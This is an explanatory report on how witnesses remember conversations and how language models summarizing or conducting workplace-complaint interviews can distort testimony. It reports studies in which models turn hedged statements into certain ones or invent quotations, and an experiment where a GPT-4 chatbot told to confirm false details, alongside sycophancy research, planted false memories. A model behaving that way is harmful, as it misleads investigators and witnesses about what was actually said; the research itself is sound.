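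A complainant could do the same. Suppose Greg made several remarks over a winter, and Nadia describes one of them, on February 6, in great detail. If HR's records show that Greg was on leave that day, she has the date wrong and may have combined several occasions. The investigator should ask about other meetings rather than conclude that he never made the remarks. But the leave record still counts against her account of February 6, so it would be wrong to find that Greg made the remark on that date.

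Dean's testimony is a single case, so it cannot show how often a witness who gets the words wrong is right about what was going on. We know that Dean was right about the larger story because of the tapes and the trials that followed. A witness who had misunderstood the situation could have described scenes just as vividly. Neisser also guesses that Dean rebuilt his memories more than most people do, since he was ambitious and the stakes were enormous.

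A model that compares an account with a recording should therefore assess each claim separately. Judging Dean's testimony as a whole to be "inconsistent with the recording" would have been correct about his description of September 15 but badly misleading about Nixon. A verdict of "broadly consistent" would have hidden that Dean attributed statements to Nixon that Nixon had not made.

### Memory for meaning and memory for words

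Psychologists distinguish gist memory (memory for the meaning of what someone said) from verbatim memory (memory for the exact words). *Conversational evidence*, an article by Stowe, Vial and colleagues (two barristers and two memory researchers), summarizes a leading explanation called fuzzy-trace theory. According to this theory, people form both kinds of memory as they listen, but the gist usually lasts longer. If only the gist is left, any exact sentence the person offers is a reconstruction from it.

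Even with single sentences, people remember the meaning better than the exact wording. *The accuracy of mothers' memories of conversations with their preschool children* (Bruck, Ceci and Francoeur, 1999) describes older experiments in which people were as likely to pick a paraphrase as the sentence they had heard, but rarely picked a sentence with a different meaning.

People also forget much of the gist. When Stafford and Daly (1984) asked 128 people to recall a seven-minute conversation five minutes after it ended, they reported about 10% of its ideas on average, and the best reported 40%. So even an accurate page of notes on a one-hour meeting covers only a small part of it.

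In 1991 Anita Hill testified that Clarence Thomas, then a Supreme Court nominee, had made sexual remarks to her when she worked for him, which Thomas denied. With that hearing in mind, Pezdek and Prull (1993), in *Fallacies in memory for conversations*, played people a recorded conversation between a man and a woman that contained four sexual and four non-sexual test sentences. They told some listeners the recording came from a singles bar and others that it came from an office. In two experiments, listeners recalled and recognized the sexual sentences better, both in gist and word for word. The advantage in gist memory was larger when they thought the setting was an office, where such talk is out of place.

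This gives an investigator a reason not to dismiss Nadia's account just because she remembers the remark well and little else about the meeting. It also suggests how two people could remember the same conversation differently, if only one of them found a remark out of place. But the listeners had no stake in the conversation and took no part in it. The experiments also measured memory for sentences that were on the tape, so we can't use them to judge whether a vividly remembered remark was ever made.

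In many disputes, it matters who made a remark as well as what was said. *Who said what and when?*, by Hope, Gabbert and colleagues, reports three experiments on this, with 44, 40 and 50 participants. In each experiment, half the participants wrote an ordinary free account of what they remembered, while the others wrote each remark on a card and placed the cards along a timeline. The researchers told both groups to give exact words only if they remembered them. They generally counted a statement as verbatim if it had at least three correct words in a row, which is a lenient test.

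The 44 people in the first experiment listened to two bank robbers for about four and a half minutes, imagining that they were hostages who could hear but not see them. After 15 minutes of unrelated tasks, the free-account group gave an average of 4.7 correct verbatim details and the timeline group gave 10.4. In each group, about 87% of all reported details were correct.

The conversations in the other two experiments were harder to follow. In the second, participants watched a nearly seven-minute film in which five activists planned an attack. In the third, they watched three short scenes from a television drama about a biker gang, each on a separate day, and described them about five days after the last.

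| Average per person | Five activists, free account | Five activists, timeline | Biker gang, free account | Biker gang, timeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verbatim details | 0.26 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Correct gist details | 8.10 | 9.35 | 9.72 | 15.00 |
| Statements matched to the right speaker | 0.95 | 4.10 | 3.24 | 8.20 |

In an ordinary free account, most people gave no exact words from these conversations, and after the activists' meeting they matched only about one statement to the right speaker. Club or housing association committee meetings often have at least five people in the room, and members may complain about them weeks later.

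The timeline looks like an easy improvement, and a model could prepare a blank one for a witness to fill in. But across the three experiments, people who used it also reported somewhat more incorrect details, though the proportion of correct details did not differ reliably between groups. The researchers did not limit or record how long people spent writing, so part of the gain may come from extra time. All the participants were silent observers, whereas complainants and respondents have usually taken part in the conversation they describe.

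### Kane's Hire: when to use quotation marks

If people mostly remember the gist of conversations, we should ask where the dialogue came from when a statement is full of quotations. The Federal Court of Australia considered this question in *Kane's Hire v Anderson Aviation* (2023), a dispute over whether a buyer had received misleading information about a two-seat aircraft. Mr Kane's written evidence presented conversations as direct speech, although most had taken place about five years earlier and some as many as nine. When Justice Jackman asked him at the end of his evidence whether these were the exact words, Kane said no, "it was more like the idea, what the conversation was about".

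Kane had followed the usual practice in New South Wales. Courts there had often rejected evidence of conversations unless it was in direct speech, so lawyers turned what a witness remembered into dialogue and introduced it with the phrase "in words to the following effect".

Jackman called this practice "logically, ethically and grammatically wrong". The logical objection is that you can work out the meaning of a remark from its words, but not the other way round. If a witness remembers only that Carl was rude about Wendy's work, hundreds of different sentences would fit. The ethical objection is that invented dialogue makes the witness's memory look better than it is. The grammatical objection is that quotation marks indicate a speaker's exact words.

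The judgment's main rule for witnesses is that the form of their evidence should match what they remember. Witnesses who remember only the gist should give it in indirect speech ("he said that the count was wrong"). If they remember a particular word or phrase, they should put only that part in quotation marks. They should use direct speech throughout only when they genuinely claim to recall the actual words. If they recall them because of a detailed note made at the time, they should mention the note and produce it. They should not put "in words to the following effect" before direct speech, because the reader can't tell which kind of memory they are claiming. The court may find witnesses less credible if they exaggerate how exactly they remember.

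Jackman was less forgiving than Neisser about how people fill gaps in their memory. *Watson v Foxman*, an earlier Australian judgment, had said that people often subconsciously construct plausible details from little more than an impression. Jackman wrote that many would find this "overly charitable". But he drew no conclusion against Kane, because nobody had warned the parties that he objected to the practice.

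Other Australian judges disagreed with Jackman about the phrase. Kennedys' *Evidence of conversations*, a law firm's review of the later cases, reports that the New South Wales Court of Appeal approved his reasoning in July 2023, but a majority of that court took the opposite view in *Wild v Meduri* in September 2024. Chief Justice Bell thought the phrase made it perfectly plain that the witness was not claiming to recall the exact words, and called the old practice a "useful discipline". Jackman had meanwhile made an adverse credibility finding against a witness who gave direct speech from conversations a decade earlier. In a later ruling, reproduced in Hearsay's *The Form of Affidavit of Conversations* (2024), he replied that practitioners and witnesses had been telling him for 35 years that the practice was artificial and misleading. LSJ, a journal for New South Wales lawyers, reports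 that federal and state courts now expect different things, but advises lawyers in every court never to make up direct speech for a witness.

Bell has a point that demanding direct speech pushes witnesses toward specifics. "He was abusive" gives an investigator much less to work with than a report of what the man said. But indirect speech can be specific too. Stowe and colleagues give the example of a witness who recalls offering a car for $10,000, the buyer agreeing if the trailer was included, and payment being due by Monday. Another witness might have only a strong impression that the two had agreed on a sale. Neither quotes anybody, but the first account contains far more that someone can check. Stowe and colleagues suggest that witnesses who have only a general impression should say so, and should also say that they do not recall the words.

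For a workplace or club file, Jackman's rules seem clearly better than the old practice. A judge in New South Wales knows what "in words to the following effect" means and can question the witness about it, but a manager who reads a summary six months later will probably remember the sentence in quotation marks and forget the phrase before it. Stowe and colleagues note that direct speech is likely to persuade people more than a general account, whether or not it is accurate.

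### One sentence from a witness

A language model can do in seconds what the lawyers in New South Wales did by hand. Suppose Priya, a clerk who was at Wendy and Carl's stock meeting, tells the HR officer, "I was at the back, but I think Carl said something like Wendy was useless at this." Here are four ways a model could summarize her sentence.

| Summary | What happened to Priya's account |
|---|---|
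| Priya heard Carl say that Wendy was useless at this. | The model dropped "I think", "something like" and her position in the room. |
| Priya thinks Carl said, "Wendy, you're useless at this." | The model turned a paraphrase into a quotation and had Carl speak directly to Wendy. |
| Carl called Wendy useless in front of Priya. | The model stated the allegation as a fact. |
| Priya, who was at the back, thinks Carl said something like Wendy was useless at this. | The model kept her account as she gave it. |

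The faithful version is only a few words longer than the other three, each of which would make Priya look like a stronger witness against Carl than she is. The third also removes her as the source.

A model summarizing an interview has to distinguish a witness's own words from the words she attributes to someone else. If the officer recorded the interview, the model can quote Priya's whole sentence, because the recording has her exact words. But it can't put Carl's remark within that sentence in its own quotation marks, because Priya did not claim to remember his wording. If she had said that she definitely remembered the word "useless", the model could quote that one word and attribute the recollection to her. It can also quote a remark in an email or chat log, because it can copy the text exactly.

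If Wendy's statement quotes Carl as saying "You are useless, Wendy", the model should not quietly change the quotation to indirect speech, because she may remember it that way. It can attribute the quotation to her statement and suggest that the officer ask her whether those were Carl's exact words and whether she wrote them down at the time.

Models can also weaken an account. If Nadia repeats Greg's remark and says she is certain of his words, the summary "Nadia felt that Greg made an inappropriate comment" is no more faithful than an exaggerated one, because it doesn't give the officer the remark or her certainty about it.

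### How often models drop the hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that makes a statement less certain, such as "I think" or "possibly". Researchers have measured what models do to hedges mainly in scientific and medical writing. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models rewrite single sentences from research findings and radiology reports. Another model then judged whether each new sentence sounded more or less certain than the original. When asked only to paraphrase, the models changed the expressed certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the scientific sentences and 24% to 38% of the medical ones. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise certainty as to lower it.

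Errors can build up when a model rewrites its own output. Claude Haiku 4.5 made 20% of the medical sentences more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. An HR officer could easily go through several rounds without noticing, by having a model tidy a transcript, summarize it, turn the summary into a chronology and draft a report from that. Producing each document from the original transcript would be safer.

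These percentages depend on a judgment that people find difficult. When Belem and colleagues asked 129 people which of two sentences sounded more certain, their answers agreed only weakly. The judging model matched the group's average opinion better than a typical individual did, so it is a reasonable but imprecise measure.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested longer documents. They marked 9,184 expressions of certainty or doubt in 1,200 clinical texts, then had three models summarize the texts for other clinicians or rewrite them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones, such as changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia". Prompting the models to preserve uncertain statements did not fully prevent this.

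In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) studied a related error, in which a summary makes a claim broader than the original. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases, depending on the model and prompt, while the Claude models did so least. For medical articles, the odds of a broad generalization were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts.

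A general request for accuracy did not help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt asked it to avoid inaccuracies, 80 of the summaries did. In the tests by Belem and colleagues, changing the prompt reduced the distortion of certainty but did not eliminate it. An officer can still give specific instructions, such as to keep every "I think" and name the source of each claim, but should check the result.

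### From medical notes to witness statements

Errors like those Peters and Chin-Yee counted can also occur in a complaint file. One was changing the past tense to the present, which would turn an event ("Greg commented on her clothes") into a habit ("Greg comments on her clothes"). Another was turning a description into a recommendation. In an investigation, a summary of the evidence might end by proposing a warning. The most common was dropping a number or a word like "most", so that a result about some people became a statement about people in general.

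That last error could erase a minority account. If four of five colleagues heard nothing and Priya heard something, "colleagues did not hear the remark" leaves out the only witness who supports Wendy. None of these studies measured how often a model leaves out a lone dissenting witness, or gave a separate rate for lost attribution. Belem and colleagues do, however, count phrases such as "according to" among the signals of certainty that rewriting can change.

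Spoken testimony may be harder to summarize faithfully than a radiology report. Doctors use "possible" and "cannot exclude" deliberately, and their readers know what the words mean. When Priya says "I think" or "sort of", she may be unsure, polite or speaking out of habit. A model tidying up her speech may remove these words along with the "ums". *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), a study of Japanese YouTube videos, found that shortening spoken transcripts tended to remove conversational hedges more than formal ones. The size of the effect depended on how the researchers set up the input. Speech in videos is closer to an interview than a journal abstract is, though the speakers are not witnesses.

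The scientific and medical studies both found that models erred toward certainty, so models probably err the same way with testimony, though probably not at the same rates. Several of the models were small or cheap versions, and those that Peters and Chin-Yee tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so the best models of late 2026 may do better. People make these mistakes too. Belem and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that media reports exaggerate about 30% of scientific findings. None of these studies compared a model with an HR officer taking notes.

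Even a low error rate could matter in a dispute with few witnesses, because under the preponderance standard a finding can depend on whether one colleague heard a remark or only thinks she did. In April 2026, the Federal Court of Australia released guidance on generative AI that lists evidence among the areas needing particular care, according to the legal blog post *GenAI* (2026).

A simple program can check that every phrase in quotation marks appears in the transcript. It would have caught the sentence that the model invented for Carl, but it would miss any dialogue that Wendy had reconstructed in her own statement and the model had copied correctly. Somebody has to ask her whether she remembers the words or only what they meant, as Jackman asked Kane.

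## Statements that change: an experiment with witnesses and detectives

On March 5, Wendy gave her first statement about the stock meeting. On March 19, she added that Carl had pointed at her. Many investigators would distrust the addition, because they expect memories to fade and hers seems to have grown. Krix, Sauerland and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency across Repeated Eyewitness Interviews*, tested whether experienced detectives judge such additions correctly.

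Eighty-four German police students watched a two-minute film in which one man asks a woman for directions while another steals her wallet. About half an hour later, they described it in writing. Some wrote down whatever they could remember. Others used the Self-Administered Interview, a booklet that asks witnesses to picture the scene again, sketch it and answer open prompts about the people and the surroundings. Both methods discouraged guessing. A week later, everyone filled in the booklet. The researchers then checked the statements against the film, using a list of 685 details.

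Another group, 81 Dutch detectives who had interviewed witnesses for an average of 13 years, watched the film and estimated how accurate the statements were. Nobody told them who the witnesses were.

| | Measured accuracy | Detectives' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Whole first statement | 87% | 46% |
| Whole second statement | 86% | 27% |
| Consistent details (in both statements) | 92% | 55% |
| Omitted details (only in the first) | 86% | 38% |
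| New details (only in the second) | 86% | 29% |
| Contradictions (the second version) | 40% | 25% |

The detectives trusted new details about as little as contradictions, but the new details were more than twice as accurate. The detectives underestimated the accuracy of every kind of detail, including consistent ones that witnesses had given twice, so part of their distrust of new details was distrust of witnesses in general. But they underestimated the accuracy of new details by 57 percentage points, compared with 37 for consistent details.

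Contradictions deserve more suspicion because at least one of the two versions must be wrong. The later version could still be right every time, if witnesses only contradicted themselves to correct a mistake, so Krix and colleagues are wrong to say that it cannot be right more than half the time. In this experiment, it was right only 40% of the time.

Contradictions were also rare, at 3.4% of the details in the second statement. Detectives who had not yet taken their course's lessons on eyewitnesses expected 19%, and those who had taken them expected 30%. By contrast, every witness gave some new details, which made up 27% of the second statement.

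The researchers also asked whether witnesses who change their statements more are less accurate overall. They used correlations, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that one quantity falls at a constant rate as the other rises. The number of new details had almost no relationship with the accuracy of the second statement (−0.03). Second statements with more contradictions tended to be less accurate (−0.50), and so did the rest of the statement, though less strongly (−0.32).

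Oeberst had found a similar gap in 2012, when students described a film twice, a week apart. Their new details were 84% accurate, but fellow students guessed that only 19% would be. People who know they are in an experiment may watch a film more closely than a real event, so for *How good are future lawyers in judging the accuracy of reminiscent details?* (2015), Oeberst staged a theft just before two law classes. A young man walked in, unplugged the projector, coiled the cord and pushed the projector toward the door. The 27 students who described this twice were 92% accurate on details they gave both times and 71% accurate on new ones. Other students guessed 22% to 26% for the new details. At least half of the students who added something got all of it right, while others got much of it wrong.

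### Why new details appear

Remembering depends partly on cues, which are things in the situation that bring part of an event to mind, such as a question, a sketch or a return to the room. Different cues bring back different parts. Wendy wrote her first statement alone at her desk. If the officer later asks her to describe where everyone stood, she may picture Carl across the table and remember his hand. She can forget other things in the same two weeks, so she may lose some details while remembering new ones.

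The results from the two interview methods fit this explanation. Witnesses who began with the booklet gave about 131 details the first time and 120 the second. Those who began with a blank page gave 106 the first time and 128 the second, when they had the booklet's prompts. New details made up 36% of the second statement in the blank-page group and 19% in the booklet group.

When Krix and colleagues asked the detectives for their reasons, 39 of the 81 said that new details come from outside influences such as media reports, other witnesses or the police. Eleven said that witnesses fill in gaps. Only one noted that a witness may be unable to recall every detail in the first interview.

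Outside influence can distort testimony. To exclude it as far as possible, the researchers told the witnesses not to discuss the film. The results show that new details can be accurate when nobody else has supplied them, but not how accurate they are after coworkers in a warehouse have discussed an incident for two weeks.

Psychologists who favor the cue explanation often add that the parts of an event are independent in memory, so a mistake about the thief's hair is weak evidence of whether the witness is right about the table. If so, no kind of inconsistency should be related to overall accuracy. The experiment found no such relation for new details, but it did find one for contradictions.

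### Evidence that inconsistent people are less accurate

Stanley and Benjamin (2016), in *That's not what you said the first time*, reached a conclusion closer to the detectives' view. They used lists of objects because an answer is either on the list or not, while it is hard to say what counts as one detail in a description of an event. For example, a witness who first mentions pants and later jeans may be repeating a detail or adding a new one.

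In one experiment, 77 students saw 60 drawings of simple objects. In another, 150 students spent five minutes with 40 real objects on a table. They then typed as many objects as they could remember, played a puzzle game for three minutes and tried again.

| Accuracy | Drawings | Objects on a table |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent items | 91% | 87% |
| Omitted items | 73% | 63% |
| New items | 72% | 69% |

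Items recalled inconsistently were clearly less accurate, but whether an item was dropped from a later statement or added to one made no reliable difference. A lawyer who attacks only the additions therefore has no good reason to single them out.

Students with more inconsistencies were also less accurate on the items they recalled both times. The correlation was −0.55 across the two experiments, or −0.25 without the most extreme students. Stanley and Benjamin suggest that people differ in how sure they need to be before they report something. Someone who reports faint memories will make more mistakes and be less likely to report the same memories next time.

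The two lines of research agree more than their conclusions suggest, since both found that consistent details were the most accurate and that new details were less accurate but usually right. *Are Two Interviews Better Than One?* (Odinot, Memon and colleagues, 2013) found the same when trained interviewers questioned 80 people twice about a film of a man stalking a woman. Consistent details were 88% accurate and new ones about 70%. Across all these studies, new details were wrong roughly two to four times as often as repeated ones, which is a good reason to check a new detail but not to disregard it.

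The studies differ on whether a person's inconsistency is related to their accuracy. Stanley and Benjamin counted new and omitted items together and found a relationship. Krix and colleagues found none for new details, and Odinot and colleagues found only a weak, statistically unreliable one for overall consistency (0.16). The instructions may explain some of this difference. Krix's witnesses were told not to guess, while Stanley and Benjamin's students had 60 blanks on a screen and had to wait five minutes before moving on, which probably tempted some of them to guess. Stanley and Benjamin's experiments also provide no evidence about contradictions, because a person who lists objects can hardly contradict an earlier list.

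Even taken at face value, a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. Stanley and Benjamin would be suspicious only of witnesses who are excessively inconsistent, since nearly everyone is inconsistent to some degree.

### From a film to a grievance

Unlike people in a grievance, the witnesses in these experiments had nothing to gain or lose. Stanley and Benjamin point out that high levels of inconsistency might still be a sign of lying in people with a motive to lie. The experiments can show that honest people change their statements, but that doesn't prove that someone who changes a statement is honest.

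The details on Krix's list also differ from those that matter in disputes like Wendy's. More than half described people, such as their hair and clothes, and only 13% described actions. Disputes like Wendy's usually depend on what someone said, and the experiments on conversation showed that people remember words badly. A new detail about where Carl stood may be as reliable as those in the film study, but a new direct quotation probably isn't.

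The delay before a first statement also matters. Krix's witnesses made theirs within the hour, whereas a complainant may wait for months. In Odinot's experiment, people first interviewed a week after the film were 76% accurate, compared with 83% or 84% for those interviewed immediately. *Do witnesses of functional/dissociative seizures recall them accurately?* (2026) found that people who watched a seizure correctly reported about two thirds of its features immediately afterwards, 59% after two weeks and 53% after seven weeks. The seizure study's measure is partly different, because it falls when people forget a feature. Krix and colleagues counted only what witnesses chose to report, and people can stay accurate by saying less or being vaguer.

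The largest difference may be that people in a workplace talk to each other. Wixted, Mickes and Fisher, in *Rethinking the Reliability of Eyewitness Memory*, compare two studies that checked witnesses' reports against security cameras. Victims and bystanders in eight assaults, who mostly described what happened, were 96% accurate. The 29 witnesses to the murder of Anna Lindh, the Swedish foreign minister, had discussed it together before the police interviewed them, and they were only 58% accurate about the attacker. The studies covered different kinds of detail, so talking may not explain the whole gap, but the comparison is still a good reason to find out whom Wendy spoke to between March 5 and March 19.

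### What confidence shows

If Wendy says she is certain that Carl pointed, the officer will want to know how much her certainty adds to the evidence. Wixted and colleagues argue that psychologists have been too dismissive of confidence. They compare it to the probability reported with a DNA match, which investigators use to decide how much to rely on the match. In one experiment they cite, people's unqualified statements about a filmed crime were 90% accurate, while statements with words like "I think" were 65% accurate. Three months after a supermarket robbery, details that witnesses gave with high confidence were 85% accurate, compared with 61% for low-confidence details.

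Their argument applies only if nobody has exposed the witness to distorting information or asked suggestive questions. The questioning must also be the first test of the witness's memory, the witness must be free to say "I don't know", and the investigator must give uncertain answers less weight.

Confidence after that is much less useful. Wixted and colleagues cite a review of 161 people whom DNA evidence had cleared after eyewitnesses misidentified them. Every witness had been confident at trial. In the 57% of cases with information about the first identification, none of the witnesses had been highly confident then. According to *Test a Witness's Memory of a Suspect Only Once*, showing someone a lineup leaves a memory of the suspect's face, which makes the face more familiar next time even if the suspect is innocent. Wendy already knows Carl's face, so she isn't at risk of this error,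 but she has probably told her story many times.

In *Eyewitness accuracy and retrieval effort*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of retelling. They interviewed 56 people about a filmed assault, then again two weeks later. Between the interviews, half were asked to write down everything they remembered on four occasions. In that group, confidence in incorrect statements rose by 6.5 points on a 100-point scale, while confidence in correct statements hardly changed. Across both groups and interviews, average confidence was still higher for correct statements (86) than for incorrect ones (72), so confidence remained somewhat useful for judging accuracy.

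The same experiment gives another reason to keep hedges in a summary. Long pauses and phrases such as "I think" were more common in incorrect statements at both interviews, even among people who had rehearsed. A model that leaves them out discards some of the transcript's best evidence about which details are doubtful.

Other recent results are less encouraging. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (2025) found that confidence did not predict accuracy at all, even under carefully controlled conditions. The researchers suspect that a friendly interviewer can make witnesses feel more confident than they should. In the seizure study, confidence was only weakly related to accuracy.

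The first test of Wendy's memory probably happens before an HR officer interviews her. She may have told a friend that evening, and she has certainly written a complaint. "I think he meant me" in an early message is better evidence of how sure she was than "I am absolutely certain" in a statement four weeks later. A model can help by quoting the earliest expression of confidence in the file, with its date. It should not turn her certainty into a score or treat growing certainty as further support for her account.

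### Why a count of inconsistencies misleads

Software that compares statements can easily count the inconsistencies in each person's account, such as 12 for Wendy and 2 for Carl. Investigators weigh internal consistency among other factors, so these counts look like evidence about who is more believable.

In Krix's experiment, witnesses gave an average of about 119 details in the first statement and 124 in the second. Roughly 29 details disappeared, 34 were new and 4 contradicted the first statement. Software that counted every change would report 67 inconsistencies, although the 63 omissions and additions need not involve any error. It would also miss about 7 wrong details that the witness gave both times, which is more than the roughly 5 wrong details among the new ones.

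The total also depends on how the officer collected the statements. Suppose the officer gives Wendy a blank page and later interviews her with a sketch and prompts, but interviews Carl thoroughly from the start. Wendy will probably add more than Carl, because the officer asked her for less detail the first time. The total also rises if the software treats "pants" and "jeans" as different details.

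Counting only contradictions would be better, since they did predict accuracy. But most people in a workplace dispute will contradict themselves rarely or never. Oeberst found only five contradictions among all 27 witnesses to the projector theft. With numbers that small, what a contradiction is about matters much more than whether there are one or two.

### How a model should report a change

A useful report would keep the changes separate and describe each one. For Wendy's two statements, it could look like this.

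| March 5 | March 19 | Type of change | What happened in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of a gesture | "He pointed at me." | New detail | The officer asked for the first time what Carl was doing as he spoke. |
| "Everyone heard it." | No mention of who heard | Omitted detail | The officer did not ask who heard. |
| "I was standing by the door." | "I was sitting opposite him." | Contradiction | The file shows nothing relevant. |
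| "I think he had the count sheet." | "He had the count sheet." | More certain | Wendy talked to Priya on March 12. |
| "It was 10:15." | "It was some time after ten." | Less precise; both can be true | The file shows nothing relevant. |

The type of change comes first because only a contradiction means that at least one statement is wrong. "Omitted" is a safer label than "forgotten", the term psychologists use, because Wendy may remember that others heard but have had no reason to repeat it. Differences in estimates of time, distance and age need some tolerance. Oeberst notes that two different estimates of someone's age can both fall within an acceptable range.

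The dates show how long after the meeting Wendy said each thing, and whether she said it before or after something that could have influenced her. The last column is the most useful and the hardest to fill. Krix and colleagues recommend finding out whether a witness came across new information between interviews and whether the interviews offered different cues. A model can do this only if it has the interviewer's questions, the answers, and a record of what each person has read or heard. If the officer uploads only two statements, the model should write that the file does not show what Wendy was asked or told. It should not supply a likely explanation, whether innocent or suspicious.

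The officer should also ask about each change that matters. The officer could ask Wendy to describe that part of the meeting again, and then ask, "How do you know that he pointed?" She might say that she remembers his sleeve brushing the count sheet, or that Priya told her. If Priya told her, the detail is secondhand and the officer should ask Priya about it. Asking "Why didn't you mention this before?" is a poor approach because it treats the addition as a fault and invites Wendy to defend herself.

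Some evidence directly supports asking people how they know. Gamoran, Raz Groman and colleagues (2025), in *Memory justifications provide valid indicators of retrieval accuracy across time*, had 421 people recall lists of words and explain why they believed each word had been on the list. These explanations were fairly reliable signs of accuracy, even after a day. But recalling a word list is very different from recalling a stock meeting, and someone with a motive could invent a reason, so the answer is better treated as a lead to follow up than as a test of accuracy.

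The officer should read Wendy both of the passages labeled contradictory and ask her to explain where she was. She may have stood up halfway through the meeting, in which case both statements are true and the model wrongly labeled them contradictory. The model should then record her explanation as a third dated statement and leave the first two unchanged.

Carl's statements need the same treatment. If he first writes that he never looked at Wendy and later says he may have glanced up, both statements go in the table under the same headings, with the question the officer had asked him.

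## Chatbot interviews and complaints written with AI

Wendy did not mention that Carl had pointed at her until March 19, two weeks after her first statement. Suppose that between the two statements she had spent an evening telling a chatbot about the stock meeting. The chatbot might have asked her to picture the room, which helped her remember the gesture. Or it might have asked how she felt when Carl pointed at her, although she had said nothing about pointing. Her second statement would look the same either way, and the officer would have to read the chat to know which had happened.

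### The misinformation effect

People who receive misleading information after an event sometimes remember it later as part of the event. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) traces the research back to experiments by Elizabeth Loftus, a co-author of the paper. In one, people watched a film of a car accident, and their estimates of the cars' speed depended on the verb in the question, such as "bumped" or "hit".

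A misleading question often mentions the false detail in passing. "Was there a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car?" is about a camera, but it implies that the robbers came by car. A witness trying to remember the camera may not object to the mention of a car. Later she may remember a car, forget that it came from the question, and report it honestly but inaccurately.

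Some people even come to remember whole events that never happened. In the "Lost in the Mall" experiment, a quarter of participants reported a false memory of getting lost in a shopping mall as children, and 35% did in a larger recent replication. A false memory of an entire recent meeting is presumably harder to create, but a workplace dispute can depend on one gesture or word, which is much easier to suggest.

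### Two hundred witnesses to a robbery

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot could produce the effect. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery at a store. After a short game of Pac-Man, 50 people answered 25 yes-or-no questions in a survey. Another 50 got the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each answer, and 50 got them from a generative chatbot, which used GPT-4 to comment on the answers. The remaining 50 went straight to the memory test. Five of the questions contained a false detail, such as a car (the robbers had walked) or a tattoo that none of the robbers had.

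In the memory test, everyone answered questions about the video on a scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". The researchers counted a false memory each time someone leaned toward yes on one of the five false details.

| Questioning before the test | False memories, same day | False memories, one week later | Confidence in them, same day (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% | 0.48 |
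| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 0.84 |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 0.81 |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 1.02 |

The percentages are shares of the five false details, although the paper sometimes describes them as shares of people. People who talked to the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.8 of the five.

The researchers, not the chatbot, planted the false details about the car and the tattoo in the questions. They instructed GPT-4 to tell people who accepted a false detail that their answer fitted the evidence, and to tell people who disputed it that their answer did not. One participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, but later reported seeing one after the chatbot replied that this did not match the records and that the tattoo might have been hard to notice.

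The experiment shows that a chatbot given false information and told to insist on it can distort a witness's memory, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary chatbots mislead people. It also had no human interviewer for comparison. A person who said the same things might have done as much damage, since earlier studies found that confirming a witness's mistakes makes false memories more likely. The chat format alone seems to matter little, because results for the scripted chatbot and the survey did not differ reliably. The replies made the difference, but the size of their effect is uncertain because each group had only 50 people.

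A week later, the generative chatbot's group had about as many false memories as before. Chan and colleagues take this as a sign that such memories are stable, but false memories had increased in the other groups, which narrowed the difference. The people who had not been questioned had almost twice as many as before, perhaps because the first memory test included a question about a tattoo. The gap between them and the generative chatbot's group shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16.

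The difference in confidence scores partly reflects how many false memories people had. A counted false memory scored from 1 to 3, so averages below 1 must include people who had no false memories and scored zero. After a week, the generative chatbot's group still scored higher than the group that wasn't questioned, at 1.12 against 0.68.

In an HR office, a model that has read the case file could unintentionally plant false details in a witness's account. Suppose the officer gives a model Priya's statement, which mentions that Carl pointed, and then has the model interview Wendy. If the model asks what Carl was holding when he pointed, it has told Wendy that he pointed. If Wendy repeats the detail, the officer will think that two witnesses support it, although it came only from Priya. A model that conducts the first interview should therefore not see the other statements. The investigator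 still has to put contradictory evidence to both sides, but can do that after each person has given an unprompted account, and should record the questions asked.

### Interviewers that only ask

Later research also suggests that the chatbot's replies cause much of the harm. *Investigative interviews are key to solving crimes*, an article by researchers at the University of Portsmouth, describes ongoing work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with or flatter the user. In that work, people who used systems that endorsed and elaborated on their accounts recalled less accurately and made more errors.

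The chatbot in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* had the simpler task of asking witnesses straightforward questions and storing the answers. Ten minutes after the event, a third of the ninety adult participants answered ChatCharlie's questions, a third answered a person's, and a third gave no early account. A week later, an interviewer questioned everyone in depth.

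Those who had used ChatCharlie then recalled an average of 57 correct details, compared with 52 for those who had first talked to a person and 38 for those who had given no early account. The first two groups were also slightly more accurate, at 89% and 90% against 85%. Since the chatbot and the person did about equally well, the benefit probably came from remembering early. A chatbot is still useful to someone who leaves a bad meeting after HR has gone home.

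ChatCharlie's designers decided in advance what it would ask. Other researchers studied whether a language model can write good questions itself. *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers* tested ChatGPT against untrained adults in interviews with children who had watched a staged event. According to *Groundbreaking study finds AI driven interviews with children may boost accuracy*, a summary by the Finnish university Åbo Akademi, the adults asked more questions, but ChatGPT's followed professional guidelines more consistently. ChatGPT also got more correct information per question and less false information overall.

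Models have a harder time outperforming trained interviewers. *Testing large language model capability in building rapport and interviewing children* found that models asked fewer questions than trained people and used fewer open prompts. HEUNI's *Academic article on AI and child witness interviewing* notes that the models' questions often produced correct details efficiently but also led to more errors about central parts of the event. The models did better at the friendly conversation before the interview, which improved the children's accuracy later.

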